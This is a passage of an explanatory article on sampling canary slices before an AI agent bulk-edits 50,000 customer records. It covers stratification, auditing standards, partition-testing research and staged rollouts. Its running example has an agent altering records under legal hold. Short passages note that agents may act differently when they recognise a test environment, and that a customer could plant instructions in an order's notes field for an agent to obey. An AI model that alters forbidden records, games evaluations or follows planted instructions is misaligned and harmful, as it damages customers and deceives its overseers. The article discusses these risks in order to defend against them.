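| Shared | 15 | 3 | 20% | 1.8% | 0.36% |
| Legal hold | 15 | 12 | 80% | 0.2% | 0.16% |
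| All | 200 | 17 | 8.5% | 100% | 1.12% |

The weighted estimate is about 1.1%. Applying each stratum's rate to the untouched records gives roughly 540 bad records, whereas applying the raw rate would give more than 4,200.

Liu and colleagues prove that an estimate of this form is unbiased for any choice of strata and any division of the slice among them, as long as every stratum contributes at least one item and the items within each stratum are chosen at random. A team that chooses its strata badly therefore loses precision, but its estimated rate is still right on average. Proportional allocation breaks the first condition when a stratum's share of the slice is, say, 0.4 of a record and gets rounded down to zero.

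Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the stratum with no failures. Zero failures in 150 ordinary records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, and 2% of 46,000 is 920 records, more than the expected failures in all the other strata combined. A proportional slice would have included 184 ordinary records and lowered the limit to about 1.6%, so the extra edge cases made this part of the estimate only slightly worse.

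### Why 12 altered legal holds should stop the run

The legal holds add only 0.16 percentage points to the estimate. A manager who saw only the 1.1% might wrongly let the agent continue, because a failure rate gives the same weight to an altered legal hold as to a misplaced postcode. Staff can correct the postcode later, but any correction to a held record alters it again.

At the observed rate, the agent would alter 68 of the 85 remaining held records. With a sample of only 15 records, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 96%, but continuing would be unsafe even at the low end, because the agent would alter about 44 more records.

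The failures can also show what went wrong. If an agent changes four out of five held records, it probably hasn't received the list of holds or isn't following it, and it may be overlooking other restrictions the company didn't think to test. The company should find the cause before the agent changes any more records. It should also set a limit on failures for each stratum before the run, and that limit should be zero for legal holds.

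Defenders of a random draw recommend blocking the agent from records under hold. This is still worthwhile, but blocks can fail. The list of holds may use old record numbers, or the agent may merge an ordinary record into a duplicate that is under hold. Including a few held records in the slice tests the block, and the test passes if none of them changes. In this example, the test altered 12 real records, so the company would have done better to use a dry run or copies for that stratum.

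### What auditing standards require

Auditors judge thousands of transactions from a small sample, and stratification is a routine part of their standards. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish regulator's version of the international standard on sampling, describes dividing a population by monetary value or by a feature that suggests a higher risk of error, such as the age of an unpaid debt. A result from one stratum applies only to that stratum, so the auditor projects the errors in each stratum separately and then combines the projections, as in the weighted estimate above.

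When many of the errors share a feature, such as a location or a type of transaction, the standard also allows the auditor to identify every item in the population with that feature and check them all. For the company, this would mean searching the whole frame for legal holds after the first few failures, without waiting to estimate the rate more exactly.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 2315* tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they cannot justify the risk of relying on a sample, and to sample from the rest. It also asks them to consider the nature and cause of errors as well as their number, and notes that discovering fraud ordinarily calls for a broader response than discovering a mistake. Under a rule like this, the company would check what the agent proposes for all 100 held records, since there are so few.

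PCAOB's *AS 1105* separately allows auditors to select items that are suspicious, unusual or have "a history of error", but it doesn't let them project the results to the whole population. Canary teams need the same rule. If an engineer picks 15 of the 900 shared records because they look likely to fail, the canary may reveal a fault sooner, but its results can't be used to estimate the failure rate for the other 885. That estimate requires records drawn at random from the stratum.

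### Starting with the hardest cases

Some engineers go further and put the hardest cases first. Will Larson's essay *Migrations* is about moving a company's engineering teams from an old software system to a new one. Larson advises showing the design to the teams that will find the move hardest and to those with edge cases, and revising it each time. The people running the migration should then work side by side with the one or two most challenging teams until those teams have moved, and only then build tools for the easy 90%. Larson warns that starting with the easiest teams can create "a false sense of security".

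*Migrations considered helpful! And the tale of the Matryoshka Migration* (2026) argues that starting with the easy parts can go wrong because the harder parts later lead people to reconsider earlier design decisions. In two migrations that the post describes, one of the first services to move was a busy central one that could have brought down the whole application. Where the main risk is inexperience with a new tool, the post suggests learning it on a little-used part of the product first.

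*Do the hard one second* (2021), from the newsletter Musings on computer systems, draws on migrations at the payments company Stripe and recommends moving one or two easy users first, to get the basic machinery working, and then going straight to the most important and difficult one. If the project is going to fail, it will then fail while it is still easy to reverse. The author had seen many migrations move a few small users and then stall, leaving the company with two systems to maintain.

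This experience comes from engineers moving software, not from agents changing records, but the point about earlier decisions carries over well. Suppose the agent merges duplicates among the ordinary records first, and the shared records then show that its rule for recognising the same customer is wrong. The company will already have thousands of merges made under that rule, and its software may offer no way to undo them. Processing hard cases early makes sense when one instruction applies to every record and the changes are permanent.

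Airbnb's experience with language models supports random sampling instead. *AI accelerated migrations at scale* (Covey Brandt, 2025) recommends taking a random sample of files, adjusting the prompt until they pass, running it on everything, and repeating the process on whatever failed. One reason is to avoid overfitting the prompt to the hardest files, since a prompt full of rules for unusual cases may do worse on normal ones.

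This approach suited Airbnb because an automatic check tested each converted file and the loop could retry any that failed. A company merging customer records has no such check and may not get a second attempt, but the warning about overfitting still applies. If the company rewrites the instruction to handle shared records, it should also test the new version on a fresh draw of ordinary records, because those are 92% of the work.

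### Unknown features and unfair tests

Stratifying doesn't help with features that nobody has noticed, and it can make them harder to find. The 1,000 records with swapped names would sit among the ordinary ones, which get fewer places in a stratified slice. This is a weak objection to a minimum of 15, which leaves 150 ordinary records and about a 4% chance of missing the import entirely, compared with just under 2% for a fully random slice. It is a strong objection to equal allocation, which leaves only 50 ordinary records and raises that chance to about one in three.

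Auditors often know that some transactions are more likely to be wrong, and they plan for those. The PCAOB standard describes sampling as especially useful for the others, about which auditors usually have no special knowledge. The ordinary stratum of a canary slice serves the same purpose because it is drawn at random from everything nobody thought to list.

Failures can also reveal features to stratify on next time. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) found that language models are unusually error-prone on some groups of questions, and tested ways to identify those groups automatically. One was to show a model the failed and successful cases and ask how they differ. Kim and colleagues searched more systematically. They first sampled all values evenly, then moved towards the values that produced failures, keeping some even sampling so that no value dropped out. In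 the best case, this needed 156 times fewer runs than even sampling to estimate the failure rate equally precisely. The method relied on having the right answer to every problem, which a company correcting addresses doesn't have.

The other objection is that a slice full of hard cases makes a sound operation look bad. Anyone who hears "17 failures out of 200" may cancel an operation that would get almost 99% of the records right. Weighting each stratum by its share of all the records corrects the overall failure rate, but that rate alone hides the results for records under legal hold, so the company should also report the result for each stratum.

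Separate results also let the company continue with only part of the operation. Once the company has found out why the agent altered the held records and has tested the block, it could let the agent correct addresses in the 46,000 ordinary records while people rewrite the instruction for the shared ones. Merging should wait, because a merge can join records from two different strata.

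## Which draw finds more failures at the same size

Software testers have argued about random and stratified draws for almost fifty years, under the names random testing and partition testing. In partition testing, a tester divides a program's possible inputs into groups and tries at least one input from each. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) traces the dispute to a 1978 book that recommended random testing for a program's final tests and a 1979 book that called it "probably the poorest" method of choosing tests. The studies that followed used simulations, algebra and programs with planted errors. None of them involved AI agents, but the arithmetic is the same for records as for program inputs.

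### The chance of seeing a failure

Let θ be the share of the frame that the agent would get wrong. A single random record comes out right with probability 1−θ, and n of them all come out right with probability (1−θ)ⁿ. The chance that a random slice shows at least one failure is therefore

$$P_{\text{random}} = 1-(1-\theta)^n$$

In a stratified slice, stratum i has its own failure rate θ_i and supplies n_i of the n records. The slice looks clean only if every record from every stratum comes out right, so with k strata the chance of seeing a failure is

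$$P_{\text{stratified}} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-\theta_i)^{n_i}$$

Both formulas assume the same record can be drawn twice, which can't happen in a canary slice. This hardly matters when the slice takes a small part of a stratum, but when it takes 15 of the 100 held records, the formula can understate the chance of seeing a failure by up to about three percentage points. The formulas also work for an agent that handles the same record differently on different attempts, as long as θ is the average chance of failure across the records.

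### A smaller gap than testers expected

Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, simulated programs whose inputs fell into 25 or 50 groups. Each group had a 2% chance of being one where almost every input failed; otherwise, less than 5% of its inputs failed. Partition testing found failures only slightly more often than random testing, though this setup should have favored it because it tests every group, including the bad ones. With 25 groups, 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests, one per group. Duran and Ntafos concluded that random testing may often be more cost-effective because it doesn't require working out the groups.

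That conclusion depends on extra tests taking little effort, which is less true of a canary slice. A script can quickly sort 50,000 records into strata, but every extra record in the slice is a real one that the agent may damage and a person has to check. With the same disadvantage, a random slice would need 256 records to match a stratified slice of 200. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* examines a similar tradeoff for automatic testing tools, where more analysis produces better tests but leaves less time to run them.

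Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found the 1984 result so counterintuitive that they looked for conditions where it would fail. They changed the number of groups, the number of tests per group and the failure rates, and random testing was at least 80% as effective as partition testing in every one of these variations. The gap widened somewhat when they made the groups with high failure rates rarer, so that random tests seldom landed in them, and random testing was 77% as effective in the worst of those runs.

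Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing has an advantage only when it puts more tests where failures are likely. Grouping inputs because they look alike achieves little. On this view, strata for shared records and foreign addresses are worth having because there is a specific reason to expect trouble there, unlike in strata that split customers alphabetically. Hamlet and Taylor also proposed "suspicion testing", which gives extra tests to parts of a program that have failed before or that the least experienced programmer wrote. A company could likewise draw extra records from an import that has caused trouble.

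Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, studied the problem with algebra instead of simulation. As Chen and colleagues explain, their analysis showed that partition testing can be much better than random testing when the failures are concentrated in at least one group, and much worse when they are thinly spread over groups that get too few tests. Weyuker and Jeng also found that partition testing is never worse than random testing if all the groups are the same size and get the same number of tests, but this result doesn't cover strata as unequal as 46,000 and 100 records.

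These comparisons treat each group's failure rate as a fixed number. Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, showed that this favours random testing, because testers don't know the failure rates beforehand. If the rates are uncertain and independent and have the same expected value, partition testing is between one and k times as likely as random testing to find a fault, where k is the number of groups. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) also argues that some earlier conclusions against partition testing were wrong.

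The example with 50,000 records shows where such an advantage comes from. Suppose the agent fails on every record in one of the four strata, and each stratum is equally likely to be the bad one. Four records, one from each stratum, are certain to include a failure, while four random records include one only 32% of the time because most or all of them are usually ordinary. With 200 random records the chance rises to 83%, so stratifying matters much less at that size. Nearly all the remaining misses happen when the bad stratum is the legal holds.

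### Why proportional allocation is never worse

In 1994, Chen and Yu extended Weyuker and Jeng's safe case to groups of any size. They proved that partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure whenever each group's share of the tests equals its share of the inputs.

The proof takes a few lines. Let p_i be stratum i's share of the frame, so that n_i = np_i. The chance that the stratified slice shows no failure is then

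$$\prod_i(1-\theta_i)^{np_i}=\left[\prod_i(1-\theta_i)^{p_i}\right]^n$$

The expression in square brackets is a weighted geometric mean of the strata's success rates. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean with the same weights, and here the arithmetic mean is the success rate of the whole frame:

$$\prod_i(1-\theta_i)^{p_i}\;\le\;\sum_i p_i(1-\theta_i)=1-\theta$$

Raising both sides to the power n shows that a proportional slice is no more likely than a random one to contain no failures. The chances are equal only if every stratum has the same failure rate, and the proportional slice's advantage grows as the rates differ more.

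Chen and Yu later proved that only proportional allocation is safe wherever the failures are. Any other allocation takes less than a proportional share from some stratum, and all the failures might be in that stratum.

The guarantee requires whole numbers of records. In the running example, the smallest slice that meets it exactly has 500 records: 460 ordinary, 30 with foreign addresses, 9 shared and 1 under legal hold. Ntafos objected in 1998 that exact proportions can require far too many tests. Chen and colleagues reply that testers can approximate them. Their method gives every stratum one record, then repeatedly adds one to the stratum with the lowest sampling rate. For a slice of 200, this produces 183 ordinary records, 12 with foreign addresses, 4 shared and 1 under legal hold. With approximate proportions, a random draw can do slightly better in unlucky cases.

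The company can also meet the condition exactly without choosing any strata. It can sort the 50,000 records by some feature, such as country or age, cut the list into 200 blocks of 250, and draw one record at random from each block. Chen and colleagues report a study of this method on published programs with planted errors. On average it did about 7.5% better than random testing, with results ranging from no significant difference to a 27% improvement. The method takes almost no extra work, so there is little reason to prefer a plain random draw when the list can be sorted usefully. But it does little for very rare records. Even if all 100 legal holds fell into the same block, the slice would include one only 40% of the time, compared with 33% for a random draw.

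Chen and colleagues describe proportional allocation as the cautious choice for a tester who has no idea where the failures are, but not always the best one. They assume that every failure matters equally, but they cite a 1993 result by Tsoukalas and colleagues that makes each group's number of tests proportional to its share of the inputs multiplied by the harm done by a failure there. If altering a held record does 100 times as much harm as any other mistake, this rule gives the legal holds 33 of the 200 places.

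### Two faults in 50,000 records

Suppose the agent has two faults. It alters 50 of the 100 records under legal hold. It also gets 500 ordinary records wrong because they are of a kind nobody has listed, such as records with a company name in the surname field.

The legal-hold fault affects 0.1% of the frame, so a random slice of 200 has an 18% chance of showing it (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). A slice with 15 held records has an over 99.99% chance of showing it (1 − 0.5¹⁵). A random slice would need about 10,000 records to match that.

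The unlisted fault affects 1% of the frame, and a random slice of 200 records shows it 87% of the time. In a stratified slice, only the ordinary records can show it. A stratified slice with 50 ordinary records shows the fault 42% of the time, and one with 150 shows it 81% of the time.

| Slice of 200 | Shows the legal-hold fault | Shows the unlisted fault | Shows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% | 87% | 16% |
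| 183, 12, 4 and 1 (nearly proportional) | 50% | 86% | 43% |
| 150, 20, 15 and 15 | Over 99.9% | 81% | 81% |
| 50 from each stratum | Over 99.9% | 42% | 42% |

Setting a minimum for each rare stratum is therefore worthwhile. Compared with a random draw, it lowers the chance of finding the unlisted fault by about 6 percentage points and raises the chance of finding the legal-hold fault by more than 80. Equal allocation adds almost nothing to the chance of finding the legal-hold fault, because 15 held records are already enough, and it halves the chance of finding the unlisted fault.

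The right minimum depends on how common a fault the company wants to catch within the stratum. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects a share θ_i of the stratum, it is enough for the slice to take

$$n_i = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\theta_i)}$$

records from it, rounded up. That is 5 records if the fault affects half the stratum, 14 if it affects one in five, and 29 if it affects one in ten. A minimum of 15 is a reasonable default, but it would miss a fault in one in ten held records about a fifth of the time. Where a single mistake is serious, the company should use a larger minimum or check the whole stratum.

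### Failures found and failures left

Under the detection formulas, a slice succeeds if it shows any failure, however few records the fault affects. Frankl and colleagues instead ask how often the program will still fail after the testers fix everything they found.

In one of their examples, a program has a large fault that causes 1% of runs to fail and five small faults that each cause 0.1% to fail. Each tester runs six tests. The operational tester draws inputs as they occur in real use and sees at least one failure 9% of the time. The debug tester divides the inputs into six groups, one around each fault, and tries one input from each group. This gives a 50% chance of hitting each small fault and a 1% chance of hitting the large one, so the debug tester sees at least one failure 97% of the time. However, the debug tester has only a 4% chance of bringing the program's failure rate down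 to 1% or less, compared with 6% for the operational tester, because the debug tester mostly finds small faults. On average, the debug tester still leaves a slightly better program, with a failure rate of 1.24% instead of 1.44%.

If the company completely fixes any fault that shows up, the expected number of bad customer records left is the number each fault affects multiplied by the chance that the slice misses it, added up over the two faults. A random slice leaves about 108 bad records, and an equal slice of 50 records per stratum leaves about 290. The equal slice is almost certain to find a failure, but it usually finds only the fault that affects 50 records and often misses the one that affects 500.

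The nearly proportional slice leaves about 93 bad records and the slice with minimums about 97. About 25 of the 93 are altered legal holds, because the nearly proportional slice includes only one held record and misses the fault half the time. The slice with minimums leaves almost no altered holds, so the minimums are worth having if a held record matters even slightly more than an ordinary one.

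These figures assume that the company chose useful strata. Frankl and colleagues warn against relying on testers' own opinion of how well they can predict failures, and recommend measuring that ability against tests drawn from normal use. A company could do this by comparing how often records in its ordinary and special strata failed in past operations. If the special strata rarely fail more often, and mistakes in them are no more harmful, the company should give their places in the canary slice back to ordinary records.

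### Airbnb's 3,500 test files

The fullest account of sampling during a bulk operation by language models comes from Airbnb's conversion of its test files. In 2024 the company set out to move nearly 3,500 files from Enzyme, an old tool for testing parts of a web page, to a newer one called React Testing Library. Engineers had estimated that this would take a year and a half by hand, but with language models it took six weeks.

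Covey-Brandt's *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* describes a program that took each file through a fixed series of steps: rewriting it, getting the tests to pass, and then clearing style and type errors. When a file failed a check, the model received the error messages and the latest version of the file and tried again. The first bulk run finished 75% of the files and left nearly 900 unfinished.

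The team then made the failures easier to study. Its scripts wrote a comment in each file recording which steps had passed, and engineers could rerun only the files stuck at a particular step. They used this in a loop that they called "sample, tune, sweep":

1. Run all the files that still fail and look for a common problem.
2. Pick 5 to 10 files that show the problem.
3. Change the prompt or the scripts to deal with it.
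4. Rerun those files to check the fix.
5. Run all the remaining files again.

After four days of this, 97% of the files were finished and more retries helped little, so engineers did the rest by hand. They started from the model's failed attempts and took about another week.

In the slides for Covey-Brandt's 2025 talk, *AI-Accelerated Migrations*, the loop begins with the random sample already mentioned, partly to avoid overfitting, whereas in the written account the engineers deliberately choose files with the same fault.

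The detection formula shows why both versions of the loop return to the files that still fail. Once 97% of the files are finished, a random sample of 10 from the whole project has only a 26% chance of containing at least one unfinished file. The automatic checks have in effect created a stratum with a failure rate of 100%, so every file sampled from it is unfinished.

Within that stratum, a random sample is better for deciding which fault to fix first, and a sample of files with a known fault is better for testing the fix. Suppose 30% of the 900 failing files share one fault and 2% share another. A random sample of 10 will include the common fault 97% of the time and the rare one 18% of the time, so engineers will tend to work on the common fault first. But only about three of the 10 files will have it, and a fix that works on just half the affected files would still work on all three about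 one time in eight. If all 10 files were chosen because they have the fault, that would happen about one time in a thousand. However, a sample chosen this way is unlikely to show whether the new prompt does worse on other kinds of file.

The rise from 75% to 97% doesn't show which method is better, because Airbnb did not compare the two, and retries and extra context also contributed. By the end, a prompt could include as many as 50 related files, and Covey-Brandt says choosing the right files mattered more than perfecting the prompt's wording.

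Random sampling did not completely remove overfitting. Covey-Brandt notes in a slide footnote that the final version of a migration script will be overfitted to the hardest files. This does little harm in a migration like Airbnb's because the easy files are finished before the later prompts run. In a canary operation, however, the company adjusts its instruction on 200 records and then applies it to the remaining 49,800, most of them ordinary, so a reworded instruction needs to be tested on a fresh slice.

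## The case for starting where mistakes are cheap

The records in a canary slice get the least tested version of the instruction. Suppose the first version gets 10% of records wrong in a slice of 200, and the company then rewrites it and brings the error rate down to 1%. The records in the slice ran ten times the risk of the rest. Some records have to go first, and supporters of a low-stakes slice want them to be ones where staff can undo a mistake, where a mistake does little harm, or where it affects only people who agreed to take part.

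Public bodies give similar advice about agents in general. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries tell organisations to begin with clearly defined low-risk tasks and widen an agent's access in phases. They also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would arguably rule out much of the work on 50,000 customer records. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests starting with trained users, a restricted set of tools and lower-risk internal systems. It advises against letting an agent write to a sensitive database unless the task strictly requires it.

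This guidance covers which people, tools and systems an agent should start with, not which records should come first within one bulk operation. Starting with a low-stakes slice of records extends the same reasoning to a smaller scale.

### When nobody can undo the change

The argument is strongest for irreversible actions. IMDA's examples are permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments, and it recommends human approval before an agent does any of them. If an agent emails 200 customers about someone else's order, the company can apologise but can't recall the emails. If the first 200 recipients are employees and the orders are invented, the same mistake does almost no harm.

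In the running example, suppose the agent makes ten wrong address corrections and ten wrong merges in its first slice. A company that saved the old addresses can restore them in minutes. The wrong merges may be permanent, as they would be in HubSpot. In a test tenant, staff could delete all the records and start again.

Undoing a change is often harder than it sounds. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* warns that rolling back database changes can be complex. AWS's *OPS06-BP03 Employ safe deployment strategies* advises against modifying existing systems in place because restoring the old version takes longer. A bulk correction nearly always modifies records in place. Restoring an address also doesn't bring back a parcel already sent to the wrong house. A team that relies on reversal should therefore practise it on a few records before the run, and check the slice before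 other systems start using the changes.

### Low value, low traffic, reversibility and consent

People call a slice low-stakes for at least four reasons, and one can apply without the others. A slice has low value if the company would lose little by losing its records, and low traffic if people and programs seldom use them. Reversibility depends on what the agent does to the records, and consent means that the people affected agreed to go first.

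| Slice | Low value | Low traffic | Reversible | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented customers in a test tenant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody to ask |
| Address corrections for customers who last bought nine years ago | Yes | Yes | If the company saved the old addresses | No |
| Merges among the same customers | Yes | Yes | Often not | No |
| A trial mailing to employees | Yes | No | No | Perhaps |
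| Large clients who joined a test programme | No | No | Depends on the change | Yes |

Choosing by value alone can cause serious harm when some records are under legal hold. A customer in a dispute with the company has probably stopped buying, so a list of customers with no recent purchases may contain an unusually large share of the 100 held records. These records look low-risk by value and traffic, but a mistake in one could do more harm than a mistake in an active account.

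Low traffic limits the harm from an error but delays its discovery. A person checking the slice will spot a wrong postcode, but may not notice that the courier's software rejects the new address format until somebody places an order. Microsoft's deployment guide recommends tracking how much people use a new version, because it can have a problem even when nobody complains. A slice of dormant customers would produce few complaints whatever the agent did to their records.

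Law firm Rajah & Tann's summary, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, describes how Dayos, a company that automates office work, considers several of these properties together. Dayos has an agent that handles internal IT requests. The company rates each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, how reversible it would be and whether human oversight is feasible. The agent resets passwords by itself, with an audit every two weeks. It can propose riskier fixes but needs a person's approval to carry them out, and it can't change anyone's permissions.

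Dayos sorts types of action, and a company with customer records could do the same before choosing a slice. The agent might correct addresses by itself, propose merges for approval and have no access to records under legal hold. Only the merges would then need to start where mistakes would do especially little harm.

### What each kind of slice can reveal

| Kind of low-stakes slice | What it can reveal | What it is likely to miss |
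|---|---|---|
| Invented records in a test tenant | Missing permissions, broken tools, failure to obey a mock legal hold | Oddities that its makers didn't think of, such as the import with swapped names |
| A copy of production data | Most wrong decisions about individual records | Effects on connected systems, such as billing and delivery |
| The company's own accounts or repositories | Problems in daily use, which colleagues can report | Problems with features that staff accounts lack, such as foreign addresses |
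| Volunteers' records | Problems in real use outside the company | Problems specific to people who don't volunteer |
| Real records of low value | Real errors and old formats | Problems specific to active or complicated accounts |

Another weakness of test tenants is that an agent may recognise them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Two hundred customers all called Test User and living at 1 Example Street would show an agent that it was being tested. IMDA recommends test environments that mirror production as closely as possible, but tells organisations to weigh this against the risk of giving an agent real-world tools too early. For example, a test tenant that can send real email is a better test of a mailing, but the agent's mistakes can reach real people.

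For work on records, a copy of the production data is usually the best of the five. The team can draw a random or stratified slice from the whole frame without risking any live record. The agent can also work through all 50,000 records in the copy, which would reveal faults that appear late in the run, such as the false matches that Han and colleagues found as clusters grew.

Running the agent on everything twice roughly doubles the AI bill. The copy also needs the same protection as the original, because it contains the same personal data. As with a dry run, applying the changes that people approved on the copy is safer than running the agent again, provided the live records haven't changed since. A copy helps less when the action reaches the outside world. For example, it can show which payments an agent would make, but not what happens when the bank receives them.

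Low-value real records avoid the problem of artificial data, but they may be easier or harder for the agent to handle than the rest. A customer who bought once, nine years ago, probably has no shared accounts or recent duplicates, but the record may use an address format that the company has since abandoned. The agent's failure rate on such records could therefore overestimate or underestimate its failure rate on the whole frame, and nobody can tell which without testing other records.

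### Starting with staff at GovTech

IMDA describes how GovTech, the agency that develops Singapore's digital government services, introduced AI coding agents to its own employees first. In October 2025, after testing for common failures and attacks, GovTech gave its developers Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode. It added Claude Code in April 2026.

GovTech limited the first phase in three ways to contain any damage. Only its own employees could use the agents, because they were a smaller group within one organisation and GovTech could train them. The agents could work only on systems with lower levels of data access that were not critical infrastructure. They also couldn't connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking agents to other software. During this phase GovTech built central logging and tested its safeguards against attacks. The second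 phase extends access to developers in other government agencies, and then to vendors and contractors.

The first phase revealed faulty network settings and an overly complicated setup. Approving the agents' requests also took too much of people's attention, so GovTech let users opt for sandboxes (isolated environments) in which agents can run some commands without asking. Finding these problems was less disruptive with one agency's staff than it would have been across the whole government. But they are problems with setup and supervision, and the case study gives no failure rate for the agents and no comparison with a rollout that started elsewhere. It is therefore weak evidence about how often the agents' own mistakes would show up in a staff-first slice.

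Starting inside an organisation can also make failures rarer, which is safer but gives fewer chances to learn how the agent fails. IMDA notes that an agent is more vulnerable to attack when it reads untrusted outside data than data maintained by trusted internal teams. A customer could type an instruction to an AI agent into the notes field of an order, whereas an employee's record is less likely to contain one. An agent that obeys such instructions could therefore pass a staff-only slice.

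### How Microsoft predicted which PCs would update well

Another way to avoid early harm is to start with items on which the operation is unlikely to fail, however serious a failure would be. Microsoft's *AI powers Windows 10 April 2018 Update rollout* (2018) describes how the company trained a model to recognise PCs that would probably update without trouble and offered them the new version first. Microsoft piloted this method during the previous update and first used it at large scale for the April 2018 update, which reached 250 million PCs in less than half the time its predecessor had taken.

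Ramesh and Stephenson (2019), in *Using machine learning to improve the Windows 10 update experience*, explain the procedure:

1. Microsoft offers the update to early adopters. These include Windows Insiders, who volunteer to try early versions, and people who go looking for the update.
2. It collects diagnostic data from their PCs on crashes, abnormal shutdowns, driver problems and cases where the system removed the update by itself.
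3. It trains several models on the hardware, drivers and applications of the updated PCs. Each model predicts a different kind of trouble, and Microsoft combines their predictions into one score.
4. It offers the update to the PCs with the best predictions.
5. It repeats the process every day with data from the latest PCs to update.

The PCs the model chose had fewer than half as many automatic uninstalls as the baseline, half as many system crashes and a fifth as many driver problems. Ramesh and Stephenson also say that chosen PCs did 5% to 40% better than others, but they don't define the measure.

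These results show that the model could tell easy PCs from hard ones, but not how much trouble the method prevented overall. Suppose 3% of PCs would have trouble with an update, and a model sorts the PCs into an easy 80%, of which 1% would have trouble, and a hard 20%, of which 11% would. If Microsoft updates the easy group first, it will see a 1% failure rate, while the remaining PCs have an 11% rate. A more accurate model would lower the rate in the first group and raise it in the second. If nothing changed before the hard PCs got the update, the total number of failures would be the same in any order.

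The benefit comes from fixing problems before the update reaches the hard PCs. Microsoft searches the diagnostic data for drivers, applications or combinations of them with unusually high failure rates, and stops offering the update to PCs that have them. Ramesh and Stephenson give an example in which PCs matching one such pattern had a failure rate of 82%, against about 3% for PCs in general. In 2018 Microsoft noticed within 24 hours that some PCs were restarting to a black screen, and blocked the update on every PC that the fault might affect. In the next 24 hours it traced the fault to a conflict with part of the Avast antivirus program, which Avast then fixed.

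If a model is trained only on the PCs it selects, its mistakes about the others may go undetected. Microsoft reduces this problem by starting with early adopters, whom the model doesn't select. It also measures saturation, its term for how much of the variety in hardware, drivers and applications has already appeared among updated PCs, and typically starts the daily training once this passes 60%. As engineers fix faults, predictions improve for PCs that were predicted to have problems, and those PCs receive the update. The most direct check on the model would be to offer the update to a random sample of PCs predicted to have problems, but Ramesh and Stephenson don't mention doing this.

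The prediction system did not prevent a serious failure in the next version. Softpedia's *Machine learning came to the rescue, company explains*, a news report, says that Microsoft released that version in early October 2018 and soon withdrew it because of a data-loss bug. The report also notes that Ramesh and Stephenson don't discuss the incident. The diagnostic signals they list might not reveal a missing file, because a PC can lose a document without crashing. Uninstalling the update might not restore the document.

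For a bulk operation, predictions are more useful for ordering the remaining records than for choosing the canary slice. If a model picked the 200 customer records most likely to go well, it would probably choose ones with complete domestic addresses and no duplicates. The company would learn almost nothing from a clean result about the 4,000 records in the special groups. After an ordinary canary slice, predictions could help the company decide which records the agent should do next and which should wait. The company could also copy Microsoft's blocks for any group that fails unusually often, such as the held records in the earlier stratified example.

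### Who should bear the first errors?

Medical researchers face a more serious version of this question when they choose the first people to receive an untested treatment. *Research Policy*, an encyclopedia article on research with human subjects, describes the philosopher Hans Jonas's "descending order of permissibility", in which researchers should be the first to test a new therapy. It also quotes the US national commission behind the Belmont Report of 1979, which said the choice should depend on how well a group can bear burdens and on whether its members are already burdened. Adults should come before children, for example, and researchers should select prisoners only under certain conditions, if at all.

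Jonas's reasoning implies that the company that wants the bulk operation should try it on its own accounts first, because its staff chose the agent and wrote the instruction, and the company gets much of the benefit. Starting with the least valuable customers is harder to reconcile with the commission's test, because a customer's value to the company is a poor measure of how well they can cope with a mistake. A large client may have an account manager who notices the error and corrects it the same day. Someone who buys only a monthly prescription may be worth little to an online pharmacy, but a wrong address could leave them without medicine.

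The strongest reason to start with low-value customers is that a mistake may do less total harm. If an error in a large client's record would disrupt deliveries to 500 people, it is reasonable to test first on an account that serves one person. Revenue should count only as far as it tracks this harm to people. An unused account would be a better choice than the account of a poor customer who relies on the service.

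Repetition makes the unfairness worse. Suppose the company runs one bulk operation a week and always takes its 200 canaries from the 2,000 customers who spend least. Each of those 2,000 would go first about five times a year. If the company drew at random from all 50,000 customers, each would go first about once every five years. A company that wants to keep choosing low-stakes records could at least rotate them, so that the same people don't test every new instruction.

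Being in the slice can also benefit a customer, because people check those 200 records one by one and can repair the agent's mistakes, while an error in the remaining records may go unnoticed for years. A customer might reasonably prefer to go first if the change is reversible, such as an address correction. But when the agent merges records and nobody can undo it, checking only confirms the damage, so fairness matters much more.

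Using volunteers avoids some of these problems, but volunteers don't replace the company's own tests. Petri's *How Microsoft Uses Machine Learning to Improve Windows 10 Update Experience*, a trade-press article, argues that the quality of Windows updates fell after Microsoft dismissed internal testers in favour of its Insider programme. One reader replied to Ramesh and Stephenson's post by asking Microsoft to stop using home users as guinea pigs. In the 2018 rollout, Microsoft said the update would arrive automatically, while business administrators could decide when to deploy it widely. A home user whose PC got a good score had not volunteered in the way that Insiders had when they agreed to try early versions.

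Employees may also find it hard to refuse when their employer asks for volunteers, so a company should let them decline without giving a reason. Even a willing volunteer can't consent for other people who use a shared account, and a wrong merge may mix the volunteer's record with that of a customer who didn't volunteer.

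## The case for starting on real production items

Employees, volunteers and dormant customers all differ in some way from the customers whose records the company most needs to get right. People who favour a production slice argue that a slice is evidence about the remaining records only to the extent that it resembles them. The surest way to make the slice similar is to take it from the same records.

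Making the low-stakes slice bigger doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent gets 1% of employees' records wrong and 6% of customers' records. Checking 200 employee records gives a rough estimate of the 1%, and checking 2,000 gives a good one, but neither reveals the 6% that the company needs to know.

*Canarying Well* (Davidovič, 2018) defines canarying as taking place in production, so a run in a test tenant would be a useful test but not a canary.

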